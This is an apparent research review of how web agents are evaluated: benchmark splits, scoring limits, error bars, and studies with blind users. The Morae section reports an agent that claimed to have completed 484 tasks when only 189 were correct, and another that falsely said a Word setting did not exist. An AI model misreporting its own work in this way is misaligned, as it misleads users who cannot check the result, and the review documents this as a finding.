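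LLaMA-2-13B has an overall score of 25.0 on TEST-VIS, between its scores on new subcategories (24.3) and new regions (25.9). The separate scores differ much more:

| LLaMA-2-13B, fine-tuned | TEST-WEB | TEST-CAT | TEST-GEO | TEST-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 24.2 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| Text, combined | 28.7 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 23.9 |
| Chat messages only | 38.0 | 37.0 | 41.9 | 27.9 |
| Typed text only | 35.9 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
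| Web addresses only | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.7 | 33.6 |

(The combined text score is lower than its three parts on every split, so it seems to include turns that the separate scores leave out.)

The text score on TEST-VIS is low because of the messages, since typed text and web addresses score about as well as on the other splits. LLaMA-2-13B's message score on TEST-VIS was only 64% of its TEST-IID score, compared with at least 85% on each of the other three splits.

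All 11 text-only models that Lù and colleagues fine-tuned had their best out-of-distribution element score on TEST-VIS, and ten had their worst text score there. The exception, the smallest version of MindAct, had a slightly lower text score on TEST-CAT. On chat messages alone, all 11 did worst on TEST-VIS.

Agents almost always sent a message when one was due. LLaMA-2-13B chose to send a message at 99.9% of the turns where the navigator had sent one, so nearly all of its lost points came from the wording or content. Even the smallest Flan-T5 model got the timing right every time. The timing may be easy to predict because a navigator usually answers soon after the instructor writes.

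The match may be poor because the model's input lacked the necessary facts. To fit that input into about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), Lù and colleagues allowed some 700 for the trimmed page and 65 for each of the ten candidate elements. The selection is meant to keep elements the agent might act on, so it may omit a flight's price, which the agent does not need to click even if it is the most important thing for the instructor to hear.

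### Is the instructor's view the cause?

TEST-VIS differs from training in more than whether the instructor can see the screen. Transport sites appear in 252 of its 444 demonstrations, and 30 of its 42 subcategories also occur in TRAIN. Agents may choose elements relatively well on TEST-VIS because they trained on many similar bookings, regardless of who gives the instructions. By contrast, every demonstration in TEST-CAT probably includes an unfamiliar kind of site.

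TEST-VIS differs from the training data in more than whether the instructor can see the screen, and it probably includes many sites or pages that were unfamiliar to the model. LLaMA-2-13B's element score fell from 35.9 on TEST-IID to 26.1 on TEST-VIS, and its score for web addresses fell from 77.4 to 33.6. If only the instructor's view had changed, there would be little reason for the address score to fall so far.

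GPT-3.5, GPT-4T and GPT-4V, which were not fine-tuned, also had their best element scores and their worst message scores on TEST-VIS. They had not trained on WebLINX conversations with sighted instructors, so over-reliance on that training can't explain their results. But the differences are small, and these models sent a message at fewer than 14% of the turns that called for one. The two LLaMA-2 models without fine-tuning don't show the pattern.

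Scoring is a further problem because WebLINX grades messages by the characters they share with the recorded ones, so "Okay" gets almost no credit if the human navigator wrote "Alright". Lù and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which an instructor asks for an email that includes a discount. The human navigator asks who should receive it, while GPT-4V might ask for details of the discount, which is also a sensible question but scores badly.

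Differences in wording affect the message score more when replies carry information. A fine-tuned model can learn that these annotators often write "Alright" or "Sure", and score well whenever the reply contains nothing else. There are many more ways to describe three flights, so the score could fall on TEST-VIS even if an agent reported everything correctly.

A low text score can be misleading, because people score low too. On the validation split, human annotators averaged 36.2 for text and 58.4 for elements, while LLaMA-2-13B scored 34.4 and 28.4. The model was nearly as good as the annotators at matching text, but only about half as good at choosing elements. TEST-VIS has no such human comparison, so it is unclear whether the drop there comes mostly from the scoring or from the agents' replies. The scoring would explain most of it if people also matched each other's messages much less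 closely on that split.

### When the agent has no screenshot

Screenshots made little difference to GPT-4V's performance on WebLINX in 2024. Lù and colleagues tested the model on familiar websites (TEST-IID), using a prompt with a description and an example of each action. It scored 13.0 with screenshots and 12.3 without. But in both cases it chose the right type of action on fewer than half of the turns, which limited how much a better view of the page could help.

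Screenshots matter much more in some recent tests. In WebForge, the 2026 suite of self-contained websites, Yuan and colleagues found that removing screenshots lowered Gemini-3-Pro's success rate from 75.9% to 59.2% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 67.1% to 51.2%. Both models still had the page's code. Many WebForge tasks depend on something visible, so a loss of 16 or 17 points might not occur on a plain booking form.

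On administrative software, an agent given only one type of input can do better with text than with screenshots. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration tasks, they generally did better with the accessibility tree than with screenshots alone. The same was true in *EntWorld* (2026), which tests agents on business software, and combining the two worked best there. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports a similar advantage for combined input in predicting when a user will step in and take over from an agent.

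More input does not always help, though. *EngiWorld* (2026) compares screenshots alone with screenshots plus an accessibility tree on 100 tasks in engineering software. The tree improved Kimi K3's score, lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's and left GPT-5.6 Sol's almost unchanged (29.8 without it, 29.1 with it). These are not web tasks, but the results show that the best input can differ even among current models.

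The form of the text also affects how well a model does. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compares the accessibility tree with the page's fuller HTML on tasks in workplace software. Stronger models did better with the HTML, and weaker ones did better with the shorter tree. A test that gives every model text in the same form can therefore favour some of them.

Despite these results, many developers now use screenshots alone. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses them as its main input because they are available on every platform, while accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues add that a page's code varies between websites and can change with a minor update, and that an accessibility tree can take up tens of thousands of tokens, while one screenshot shows the same content compactly.

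MolmoWeb, an agent with eight billion parameters, completed 78.2% of tasks on WebVoyager and 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web, two tests on real websites. It needs no accessibility tree when it is in use, yet it beat agents built on the much larger but older GPT-4o that received both a tree and labelled screenshots. This does not show that the tree is useless, because much of MolmoWeb's training data came from another agent that worked from accessibility trees. Gupta and colleagues converted that agent's choices into positions on a screenshot.

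An unlabelled button may stop a text-only agent at the same point as the blind screen-reader user it is supposed to help. An agent with screenshots may recognise the button by its icon, but the user has no easy way to check whether the agent was right.

### What blind and low-vision people needed to know

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied four blind or low-vision people who used a web agent on real websites for a week. The participants used it for their own tasks, such as shopping, booking travel and editing documents. The agent was a modified version of the open-source TaxyAI and ran on GPT-4 by default.

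The participants sent 638 queries, of which 576 were tasks that the agent could in principle carry out. It reported that it had completed 484 of these, but only 189 were actually done correctly:

| Outcome when the agent reported "completed" | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 189 | 39% |
| The agent made a mistake in carrying out the task | 113 | 23% |
| The user had left out a necessary detail | 107 | 22% |
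| Several options fitted the request and the agent picked one | 75 | 15% |

A participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same lowest price but different ratings, and the agent put one in the basket without mentioning the others. A sighted user could have noticed them on the page. According to Peng and colleagues, participants did not know they had a choice in 95% of such situations. One said, "Without this interview I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price."

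The agent was still useful. In a comparison on selected tasks, participants completed 40% with it and 25% with a screen reader alone, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217. But they wanted it to tell them more:

- which options were available and how they differed
- which details they still had to supply
- what the agent was doing while it worked
- whether the result was correct, with a chance to undo it
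- what the website could do, and how to do it themselves with a screen reader

A longer study found similar needs outside the browser. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent for three weeks in desktop programs such as Word and Excel. GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands and partly completed another 34%. Some participants avoided sensitive tasks such as banking, and some stopped trying the kinds of task that had failed before, so the success rate covers only tasks people chose to give the agent.

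Some of the errors would be particularly hard for a blind user to detect. When one participant asked for custom margins in Word, the agent couldn't find the setting and wrongly reported that it didn't exist. In another case, it chose to save a file as a PDF but never pressed the final "Save" button, which someone watching the screen would notice because the window was still open.

Participants did not always want the agent to take over. Some wanted it to explain an unfamiliar menu or tell them where they were so that they could continue on their own. They also wanted to be consulted before the agent did anything hard to undo. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important", one of them told Kodandaram and colleagues.

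Giving users more information is not enough if they can't follow or trust it. Screen-reader users in *From Struggle to Success* (2026), a study of an assistant that guides people through computer tasks, complained that general AI assistants gave long, unstructured answers. People interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) often had no independent way to check an AI's description of an image or document. One caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. A confident but false message can therefore do more harm than an obvious failure.

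### Following the agent and taking over

Blind people also find it hard to take over from an agent halfway through, because most agents work by pointing and clicking. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded eight sighted and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday computer tasks, 12 of them mainly on the web. The sighted group averaged 52 mouse actions per task, while the blind and low-vision group averaged none.

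Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt the same tasks under three conditions. With a mouse and keyboard, it completed 78.3% of them. With the keyboard alone, it completed 41.7%, although it could still see the whole screen and had twice as many steps. Its success rate on the web tasks fell from 83.3% to 50%. With the screen magnified to 150%, it completed 28.3% of all tasks, but that figure is uncertain because they also write that the agent completed only two tasks in this condition.

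If a person only wants the task done, the agent should use whichever method is faster, including the mouse. The keyboard matters when the person wants to follow the steps, learn them or continue from where the agent stopped. The blind and low-vision participants completed about 85% of the tasks in an average of 211 seconds, while the keyboard-only agent took 651 seconds.

### Teaching an agent when to ask

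Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent meant to pause when the user has a choice to make. At each step it checks whether the request is incomplete or several options fit. If so, it gathers the relevant details from the page, pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. It also plays sounds for clicks and typing, and can check the result at the end.

They tested it on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause at a particular step. The test therefore covers when to ask a question, whereas in WebLINX nearly every fine-tuned model gets that timing right.

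| Agent | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| OpenAI Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |

Morae was better than Operator at stopping for a choice but worse at tasks it should have finished alone. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or too early. Its small overall lead depends on the test having equal numbers of both kinds of task. If only a quarter of tasks had needed a pause, Operator would have scored higher, at about 54% to Morae's 50%.

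Ten other blind and low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and TaxyAI on nine tasks. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. With Morae, they also made more choices that matched their preferences. Morae took 129 seconds per task compared with 87 for Operator, mainly because it gave participants decisions to make. Participants found Operator's results hard to verify because it showed its remote browser as a stream of images, which a screen reader cannot read.

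All ten preferred Morae, but they disagreed on how often an agent should stop. One was comfortable letting it proceed alone and suggested letting users set the number of interruptions.

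## How far can a difference between two splits be trusted?

MindAct's 13-point gap between familiar and new websites in Mind2Web is probably real, but on reasonable assumptions its true size could be from about 5 to 21 points. Differences of one to three points, such as those between the out-of-distribution splits of WebLINX, could easily come from which websites are in each split. Even a precise difference can be misleading, because some test tasks closely resemble training tasks, offline scoring accepts only the recorded way of doing a task, and most splits change several things at once.

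### Test tasks that resemble training tasks

Cross-Task is meant to contain new tasks on familiar websites, but *AdaptAgent* (Verma, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) found substantial overlap between some of its tasks and the training tasks. For example, one training task is "add Prometheus movie to watchlist" and a Cross-Task one is "add The Wire to the watchlist", so an agent that has learned the clicks for the first only has to change the title to do the second.

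Overlap of this kind raises the in-distribution score and so widens the generalisation gap. Suppose 30% of Cross-Task tasks have a near-copy in the training data, and an agent gets 70% of steps right on those but only 45% on the rest. Its Cross-Task score is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 45 = 52.5%. If it scores 40% on new websites, the gap is 12.5 points, but 7.5 of those come from the near-copies. On tasks without a near-copy, the agent scores only 5 points higher on familiar websites than on new ones.

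Verma and colleagues measured the resemblance with Jaccard similarity, the same ratio that WebLINX applies to boxes on a page, calculated here on words:

J = different words in both tasks ÷ different words in either task

The two watchlist tasks share three of their seven distinct words ("add", "to" and "watchlist"), so J = 3/7 = 0.43. A search for the cheapest flight from London to New York and one from New York to Toronto share 8 of their 16 distinct words, so J = 8/16 = 0.50.

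To repair the split, they pooled the training and Cross-Task tasks and compared every pair on the same website. They then moved the tasks that least resembled any other task on their website into a new Cross-Task set, and kept both sets at their original sizes. Suppose a restaurant site has four tasks and two of them must go into the test:

| Task | Highest similarity to another task | New split |
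|---|---|---|
| Book a table for two on Friday | 5/9 = 0.56 | Training |
| Book a table for four on Monday | 5/9 = 0.56 | Training |
| Cancel my booking for Friday | 2/10 = 0.20 | Cross-Task |
| Find restaurants with outdoor seating | 0 | Cross-Task |

A random split could have put one of the table bookings in training and the other in the test. The repair keeps them together.

Results on the amended split are consistent with overlap having inflated the gap. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned CogAgent, an 18-billion-parameter model that works from screenshots. Its step success rose from 25.1% to 54.4% on the amended Cross-Task set and from 21.3% to 47.1% on Cross-Website. The gain on new websites was 88% of the gain on familiar ones, compared with 75% for Flan-T5-XL on the original splits. But the models differ, and CogAgent has no score on the original Cross-Task set, so these results can't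 establish how much of the difference between 75% and 88% came from the repair.

The repair may also go too far, because it fills the test with the most unusual tasks on each website. CogAgent gained 32.4 points on Cross-Domain but 29.3 on the amended Cross-Task set, even though it had trained on the Cross-Task websites. The tasks in the amended set may just be hard. It would be safer to keep the randomly chosen test tasks and remove their near-copies from the training data. This would leave fewer training examples, but the test would still represent ordinary tasks. Word counts would miss some copies either way, since "reserve seats" and "book a table" have no words in common.

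### Ten websites are a small sample

The tasks in a split are a sample of all the tasks an agent might face, and a different sample would give a different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

MindAct completed 5.1% of the 177 Cross-Website tasks, so the standard error is √(0.051 × 0.949 ÷ 177) = 0.0165, or about 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 2% to 8%.

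This is too optimistic, because tasks on the same website are not independent. An agent that can't work a site's date picker will fail many of the tasks there. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for such links. If every website has m tasks, and the scores of two tasks on the same site have a correlation of ρ, it simplifies to:

clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

At ρ = 0, this is the ordinary standard error. At ρ = 1, every task on a site gives the same result, so the split has only as many independent observations as websites.

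The standard error therefore depends on the number of websites. Cross-Website probably has ten, the number that the data card in Voxel51's *mind2web multimodal test website* lists for the cleaned release, which makes 17.7 tasks per site. If ρ is 0.1, the clustered standard error is 1.65 × √(1 + 16.7 × 0.1) = 2.7 points, and the 177 tasks give about as much information as 66 independent ones. Under the other possible reading of the Mind2Web paper, there are 30 websites, and the standard error would be 2.0 points.

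The assumed correlation of 0.1 is not extreme. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for three language-model tests with groups of related questions. The clustered errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary ones, which by the formula above implies correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

The same method gives rough margins for the differences between splits. The estimates below group Mind2Web tasks by website and WebLINX turns by demonstration, and assume a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They also assume a standard deviation of 30 points in step success across Mind2Web tasks and 40 points in scores across WebLINX turns.

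| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, Cross-Task minus Cross-Website | 13.1 | 4.3 | 5 to 21 |
| MindAct, Cross-Domain minus Cross-Website | 0.7 | 4.0 | −7 to 9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, Cross-Task minus Cross-Website | 4.3 | 4.5 | −5 to 13 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, TEST-WEB minus TEST-CAT | 2.7 | 1.5 | −0.1 to 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, TEST-WEB minus TEST-GEO | 1.1 | 1.4 | −1.6 to 3.8 |

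Only MindAct's loss on new websites is clearly different from zero. Scores on new websites and new domains are nearly tied, but the true penalty for a new domain could be several points or nothing. Qwen3-VL, the 2026 model, has a small measured gap, but its true gap could be zero or as large as MindAct's. The evidence that gaps have narrowed is somewhat better than these intervals suggest, because the older and newer agents were tested on mostly the same websites, so an unlucky choice of sites would have lowered all their scores.

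The WebLINX intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat demonstrations on the same website as independent and TEST-CAT has only 19 websites in its new subcategories. TEST-CAT was harder than TEST-WEB for all 14 fine-tuned models, but this adds little evidence because they were all tested on the same sites.

The 50-task samples that Deng and colleagues used for GPT-4 illustrate sampling error. On Cross-Domain, MindAct with the large version of Flan-T5 scored 37.3% on the full split and 27.6% on the 50 tasks. Some comparisons also reversed, although Deng and colleagues write that the relative performance of methods and splits stayed the same. The large version beat the base version by 5.7 points on the full Cross-Domain split but trailed it by half a point on the sample.

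Repeated runs don't measure the error that comes from the choice of tasks and websites. MindAct's Cross-Website score had a standard deviation of 0.2 points over five runs with different random groupings, but every run used the same ten websites. The estimated standard error from the choice of tasks and websites is 3.7 points, about 18 times as large. Lù and colleagues fine-tuned each WebLINX model only once, with a fixed seed, because of the cost, so their results don't even measure the variation between training runs.

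Adding websites would reduce the standard error much more than adding tasks on the same websites. Ten times as many tasks on Mind2Web's ten websites would lower it from 3.7 to only 3.1 points. WebGym, the 2026 training environment, takes each of its 1,167 test tasks from a different site, so the standard error of a 42.9% success rate is about 1.4 points. With about 18 tasks per site, as in Mind2Web, a test would need about 240 websites in each split to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

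Researchers can also make a comparison between two models more precise by testing both on the same tasks and comparing them task by task, as Miller advises. Models tend to do badly on the same tasks, and pairing the results cancels out this shared difficulty. If two models each have a standard error of 2.7 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points with pairing and 3.8 without it. This method can't be used directly on a generalisation gap, because the two splits contain different tasks. It can make the comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning more precise, and that comparison serves as a control for difficulty. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates clustered and paired standard errors from a table of individual results. If a suite published its results by task and website, anyone could use the library to check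 its differences.

### One recorded path among several

Offline evaluation compares an agent's actions with one person's choices, so it counts some good actions as mistakes. Suppose the worker who recorded a booking at Lucia's first set the number of guests and then the date. An agent that starts with the date is marked wrong on the first step. At the second step it receives a page with the guests already filled in, chooses the date and is marked right. The agent made no mistake, but its step success is 50% and the task counts as a failure.

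Mind2Web accepts equivalent elements on the same page, such as a button and its label, but not a different route to the same result. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this produces false negatives. They published the recorded network traffic along with the pages, which might let later researchers replay some alternative routes. In WebLINX, Lù and colleagues also say that fixed demonstrations cannot meaningfully test what an agent would do on another path.

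Their comparison with three human annotators gives an idea of how much this lowers scores. Together with the original recording, it provides four human actions at each of 134 validation turns. Lù and colleagues scored each person's action against the closest of the other three, and each model's action against the closest of all four:

| | Type of action | Elements | Text | Overall | Share of navigator's overall score |
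|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original navigator | 95.5 | 56.2 | 40.2 | 48.1 | 100% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, fine-tuned | 91.0 | 28.4 | 34.4 | 31.5 | 65% |
| GPT-4V, not fine-tuned | 54.5 | 20.5 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 31% |

People nearly always agreed on the type of action but often chose a different element or different words. An agent that acted as sensibly as the original navigator would therefore score about 48 out of 100 on these turns, and probably less under the normal rules, which accept only one recorded action as a match.

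The human score of 48 doesn't carry over to other splits, where people might score higher. The turns used to measure it were evidently harder than average. LLaMA-2-13B scored only 31.5 on them, even though it could match any of four actions, compared with 38.0 on the whole validation split, where it had only one to match.

Imperfect scoring shrinks the gap in points between two splits if the human score is the same on both, but the share of its score that an agent keeps from one split to the other stays roughly the same. A difference in the human score can produce a gap by itself. Suppose people would score 60 on familiar websites and 50 on new ones because the new sites offer more routes to the same result. An agent that always reached 70% of the human score would get 42 and 35, a gap of seven points without any loss of ability.

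Fine-tuning may add to the problem, because an agent can learn which of several good routes the annotators usually took on a familiar website and get credit for following them. On a new website it has to guess. Part of the gap in scores may therefore come from not knowing the annotators' habits, which a user would never notice. A model without fine-tuning hasn't learned these habits for either kind of site, so it is a less exact control than it seems.

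Lù and colleagues estimate that three annotators would need about ten months to collect alternative actions for all the test splits. Sampling each split would take much less time. With 134 turns per split, researchers could express each agent's score as a share of the human score on that split, though each human score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

### Changing one thing at a time

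TEST-CAT, TEST-GEO and TEST-VIS each combine the change they are named for with other changes. Larger samples would make estimates of the combined effect more precise but would not show how much each change contributes.

A factorial design would, because it varies each factor both separately and together with the others. Here the factors are the website, its category, its region and whether the instructor can see the screen. Four factors with two settings each would normally give 16 combinations, but a site from a new category or region is always a new site too. That leaves five groups of websites:

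| Group | Website | Category | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |
| B | New | Familiar | Familiar |
| C | New | New | Familiar |
| D | New | Familiar | New |
| E | New | New | New |

Annotators would record every task twice, once with an instructor who sees the screen and once with one who does not. Different pairs of people should make the two recordings, so that nobody already knows the way. This gives ten test conditions, and each effect has its own comparison:

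| Effect | Comparison of scores |
|---|---|
| New website | A minus B |
| New category | B minus C |
| New region | B minus D |
| Instructor cannot see the screen | Within A, seeing minus not seeing |
| Extra loss when category and region are both new | (D minus E) minus (B minus C) |
| Extra loss on new websites when the instructor cannot see | Loss from not seeing in B minus the same loss in A |

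The first three comparisons use only recordings where the instructor can see the screen. Mind2Web covers groups A, B and C, all with popular American sites. TEST-GEO mixes D and E.

The groups still contain different websites, and those in B might just be harder than those in A. Researchers can remove this problem for new websites by swapping the training data. They divide the websites into two sets, P and Q, fine-tune one copy of the model on each, and test both copies on new tasks from both sets. With invented scores:

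| | Tested on P | Tested on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on P | 50 | 32 |
| Trained on Q | 42 | 40 |

Both copies do better on P, so its websites are easier. On familiar websites the two copies average (50 + 40) ÷ 2 = 45, and on new ones (42 + 32) ÷ 2 = 37, so the gap due to familiarity is eight points. Someone who trained only on P would report a gap of 50 − 32 = 18 points, ten of which come from the difference in difficulty. Because every website appears once as familiar and once as new, researchers can also compare the results site by site, which reduces sampling error.

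The same exchange works for categories and regions if researchers swap whole categories or regions between the training sets. It requires fine-tuning each model at least twice, and it controls what a model sees in fine-tuning but not in pretraining.

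## How is generalisation tested in agents built on large pretrained models?

Researchers now often train an agent on one set of websites and test it on a separate benchmark, or remove the test websites from a very large training set. They then compare the model's results before and after training. In several studies from 2026, this training raised the success rate on websites outside the training set, in one case from 33.3% to 51.5%. But neither design can show that the websites were new to the underlying model, because its pretraining data may have described them or its later training may have included tasks on them.

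### What a pretrained model may already know

Suppose Lucia's takes bookings through a service that thousands of restaurants use. A model that nobody has fine-tuned on Lucia's website could still have come across it, or something very like it, in several ways:

| What the model has met | What it could bring to the test |
|---|---|
| Pages from Lucia's website | The names of its sections and their addresses |
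| The booking service's help pages | The order of the steps |
| Practice sessions on other sites that use the service | Where the controls are and how they respond |
| The test's own tasks and recorded solutions | The answers |

A model tested on a private copy of a website may still have been trained on material from the real site. WebArena runs its own copies of GitLab (a service for storing and sharing program code), Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. A model's training data is unlikely to include those copies, but it very probably includes pages from the real sites and instructions for using them.

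Some models have also been trained to use websites before researchers train them further. For WebGym, Bai and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL and attribute its strong initial results with the official prompt to earlier training on data from web environments. This is evidence that the model was trained on websites in general, but not that it was trained on any particular test website.

Benchmarks also overlap. Bai and colleagues built WebGym from ten existing collections of tasks and chose not to hold out any whole collection, because many share websites, domains or kinds of task. One of these, PAE-WebVoyager, has 128,499 generated tasks on only 13 websites. If another benchmark used those websites, an agent trained on PAE-WebVoyager would already have practised on them extensively.

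Comparing a model before and after training keeps its pretraining constant, but earlier exposure to a test website can still affect the result. The model's score on a "new" booking website might rise because training taught it to use a service absent from its pretraining data, or only because training helped it apply information about the service that was already in that data.

The gain can also come simply from learning the exact format in which an agent has to write its actions. A model that often gets this format wrong will improve on every website once it learns it.

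### Training on one benchmark and testing on others

According to *WEASEL* (Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues, 2026), most recent studies train an agent on some of a benchmark's tasks and test it on the rest. This tests the agent on new tasks on familiar websites, as in Mind2Web's Cross-Task split. A different benchmark is a harder test because the websites are usually new too.

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained small models on WebArena's six websites and tested them on four other benchmarks too. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces examples from which a smaller "student" learns. Here the teacher was Gemini 3 Pro, and it did the work that people did for Mind2Web:

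1. It invented 250 users with different backgrounds and goals, and explored all six websites as each of them.
2. It wrote two tasks from each of these 1,500 explorations, with hints about what a successful result would look like.
3. It attempted the 3,000 tasks without seeing the hints.
4. It judged each attempt with the help of the hints, and Lù and Reddy kept the 2,322 that it marked as successful.

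They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on the 16,353 steps in those attempts. The last column below shows how much of the initial gap between this student model and the teacher was closed by fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Teacher | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (new tasks, same websites) | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 52% |
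| VisualWebArena | 28.5% | 33.9% | 49.0% | 26% |
| WorkArena, level 1 | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 39% |
| WorkArena++, level 2 | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% | 19% |
| MiniWoB | 63.2% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 50% |

The student scored ten points higher on WorkArena's level 1 than on the websites it had trained on, because the WorkArena tasks are easier for a capable agent, as the teacher's scores show. The difference between the two scores is therefore not a meaningful generalisation gap, and the gain on each benchmark is more informative.

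WorkArena runs on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for internal requests and records. Its level 1 tasks include creating a record, filtering a list and ordering from a catalogue. ServiceNow looks nothing like the training websites, but some of the work is similar. Within WebArena, the student improved most on GitLab (18.8 points) and on a shop's administration pages (18.0 points), which also involve many forms. The 18.2-point gain on WorkArena therefore suggests that skill with forms transfers to a new platform. The gain is weaker evidence that the student can handle unfamiliar procedures. WorkArena++ tasks combine several procedures on the same platform, and the student still failed them more than nine times in ten.

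The gain on WorkArena is unlikely to be due to chance, since the test had 330 episodes. But all of them take place on one platform, so the result doesn't show how much the gain would vary across platforms. The gain also depended on the size of the student model. A version with four billion parameters gained 11.2 points, and one with two billion gained 2.5.

VisualWebArena is built on WebArena's infrastructure and, like WebArena, includes a shop and a forum. Lù and Reddy's description of all the benchmarks except WebArena as fully out-of-distribution is therefore too strong. Despite this overlap, the student gained less on VisualWebArena than on WorkArena, perhaps because many VisualWebArena tasks depend on images.

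Some of the gains may come from learning the action format. Lù and Reddy ran every benchmark through BrowserGym, so the student could use the same format on all of them. The smallest student rose from 11.8% to 38.6% on MiniWoB, a set of miniature pages that test basic skills such as clicking the right button, but gained only 2.5 points on WorkArena. The untrained model may often have answered in the wrong format, which would help explain the large gain on MiniWoB.

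### Choosing which steps to train on

Recorded sessions contain detours and repetition, and an agent that trains on all of them may learn the habits of particular websites. Weasel, the method that Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues propose, keeps a fixed number of steps from each session. It looks for steps that are relevant to the goal and different from one another, by choosing the set J with the highest value of

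Σ importance(j) + λ × Σ difference(i, j).

The first sum covers every step j in the set, and the second covers every pair of steps. Both measures use BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. Importance is the similarity between the goal and the page. The difference between two steps is either 1 minus the similarity of their pages or 1 minus the similarity of their answers (the reasoning and the action), whichever is larger. The weight λ sets how much variety counts, and Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues set it to 1.

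Suppose a recorded booking at Lucia's includes setting the number of guests, setting the date, needlessly reopening the guests menu and opening the privacy policy by mistake. With invented scores and room for two steps, three of the possible pairs compare as follows:

| Pair of steps | Importance | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set guests, set date | 0.80 + 0.78 | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Set guests, reopen guests menu | 0.80 + 0.79 | 0.05 | 1.64 |
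| Set guests, open privacy policy | 0.80 + 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.70 |

If the method scored only importance, it would choose the two steps on the guests menu, but it also scores how different the steps are, so it chooses a guests step and the date step. Checking every possible set would take too long in a real session, so the method starts with the best pair and keeps adding the step that raises the total score most. It compares steps only within one session, so it removes repetition there but does not select for a wider range of websites.

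Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues applied it to AgentTrek, a collection of about 52,000 steps that other researchers had generated from web tutorials. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 selected steps and tested them on benchmarks they had not used for training. These are the success rates for two of the models:

| Model and training data | WebArena | MiniWoB | WorkArena, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
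| Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 5.2% | 41.8% | 4.8% |
| All 52,000 steps | 8.7% | 44.6% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 random steps | 8.1% | 46.7% | 9.8% |
| 10,000 steps chosen by Weasel | 9.5% | 48.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 18.0% | 61.1% | 35.2% |
| All 52,000 steps | 18.2% | 59.4% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 random steps | 17.5% | 61.4% | 33.9% |
| 10,000 steps chosen by Weasel | 19.2% | 61.9% | 38.8% |

Randomly selected steps are the fairest comparison for Weasel, because both sets contain the same amount of data and use pages trimmed to the area around the correct element. Weasel beat random selection in all 15 comparisons (three models on five test sets), but the median advantage was only 1.7 points. One test set is a subset of another, so the 15 results are not independent.

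Training Qwen3-8B on all 52,000 steps sometimes made it perform worse than it did with no training. The losses were much larger when the pages were trimmed. On WorkArena, the score fell from 35.2% to 15.5% with trimmed pages, compared with a drop of 1.9 points with untrimmed pages. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues attribute the losses to reasoning text in the training data that came from another model and differs in style from Qwen3's own. Style is unlikely to be the only cause of the larger drop, because the loss was so much smaller with untrimmed pages. For this model, Weasel also replaces that text with reasoning that Qwen3 writes itself, so its choice of steps may not account for all of its advantage.

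### Removing the test websites from a large training set

In WebGym, training on a much larger set of websites raised Qwen3-VL's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites excluded from training. The agent attempts tasks on live websites, GPT-4o judges the results against a list of criteria, and the agent learns only from the successful attempts.

To test whether the variety of websites mattered, Bai and colleagues removed a random half of the 24 subdomains from training. Peak success on the unchanged test fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. A shortage of tasks can't explain the drop, because about 150,000 remained and the run used only about 36,000 attempts. Chance is also less likely, since two runs of the full version stayed within 0.4 points of their average. But Bai and colleagues give a single figure for the reduced version, so the loss could have been larger or smaller with another half of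 the subdomains.

This experiment comes close to testing new categories, because the test still included kinds of website that the reduced training set lacked. However, Bai and colleagues divided the results by difficulty and didn't score the removed and remaining subdomains separately, so we can't tell whether the agent did worse mainly on the categories missing from its training.

Variety was also only one source of WebGym's improvement. Giving the agent fewer steps per attempt during training raised its peak from 38.2% to 42.9%, a larger gain than came from restoring the missing subdomains. GPT-4o judged the attempts in both training and testing, so the agent may have partly learned what GPT-4o accepts. Requiring the agent to meet every criterion on the list reduces this problem but does not remove it.

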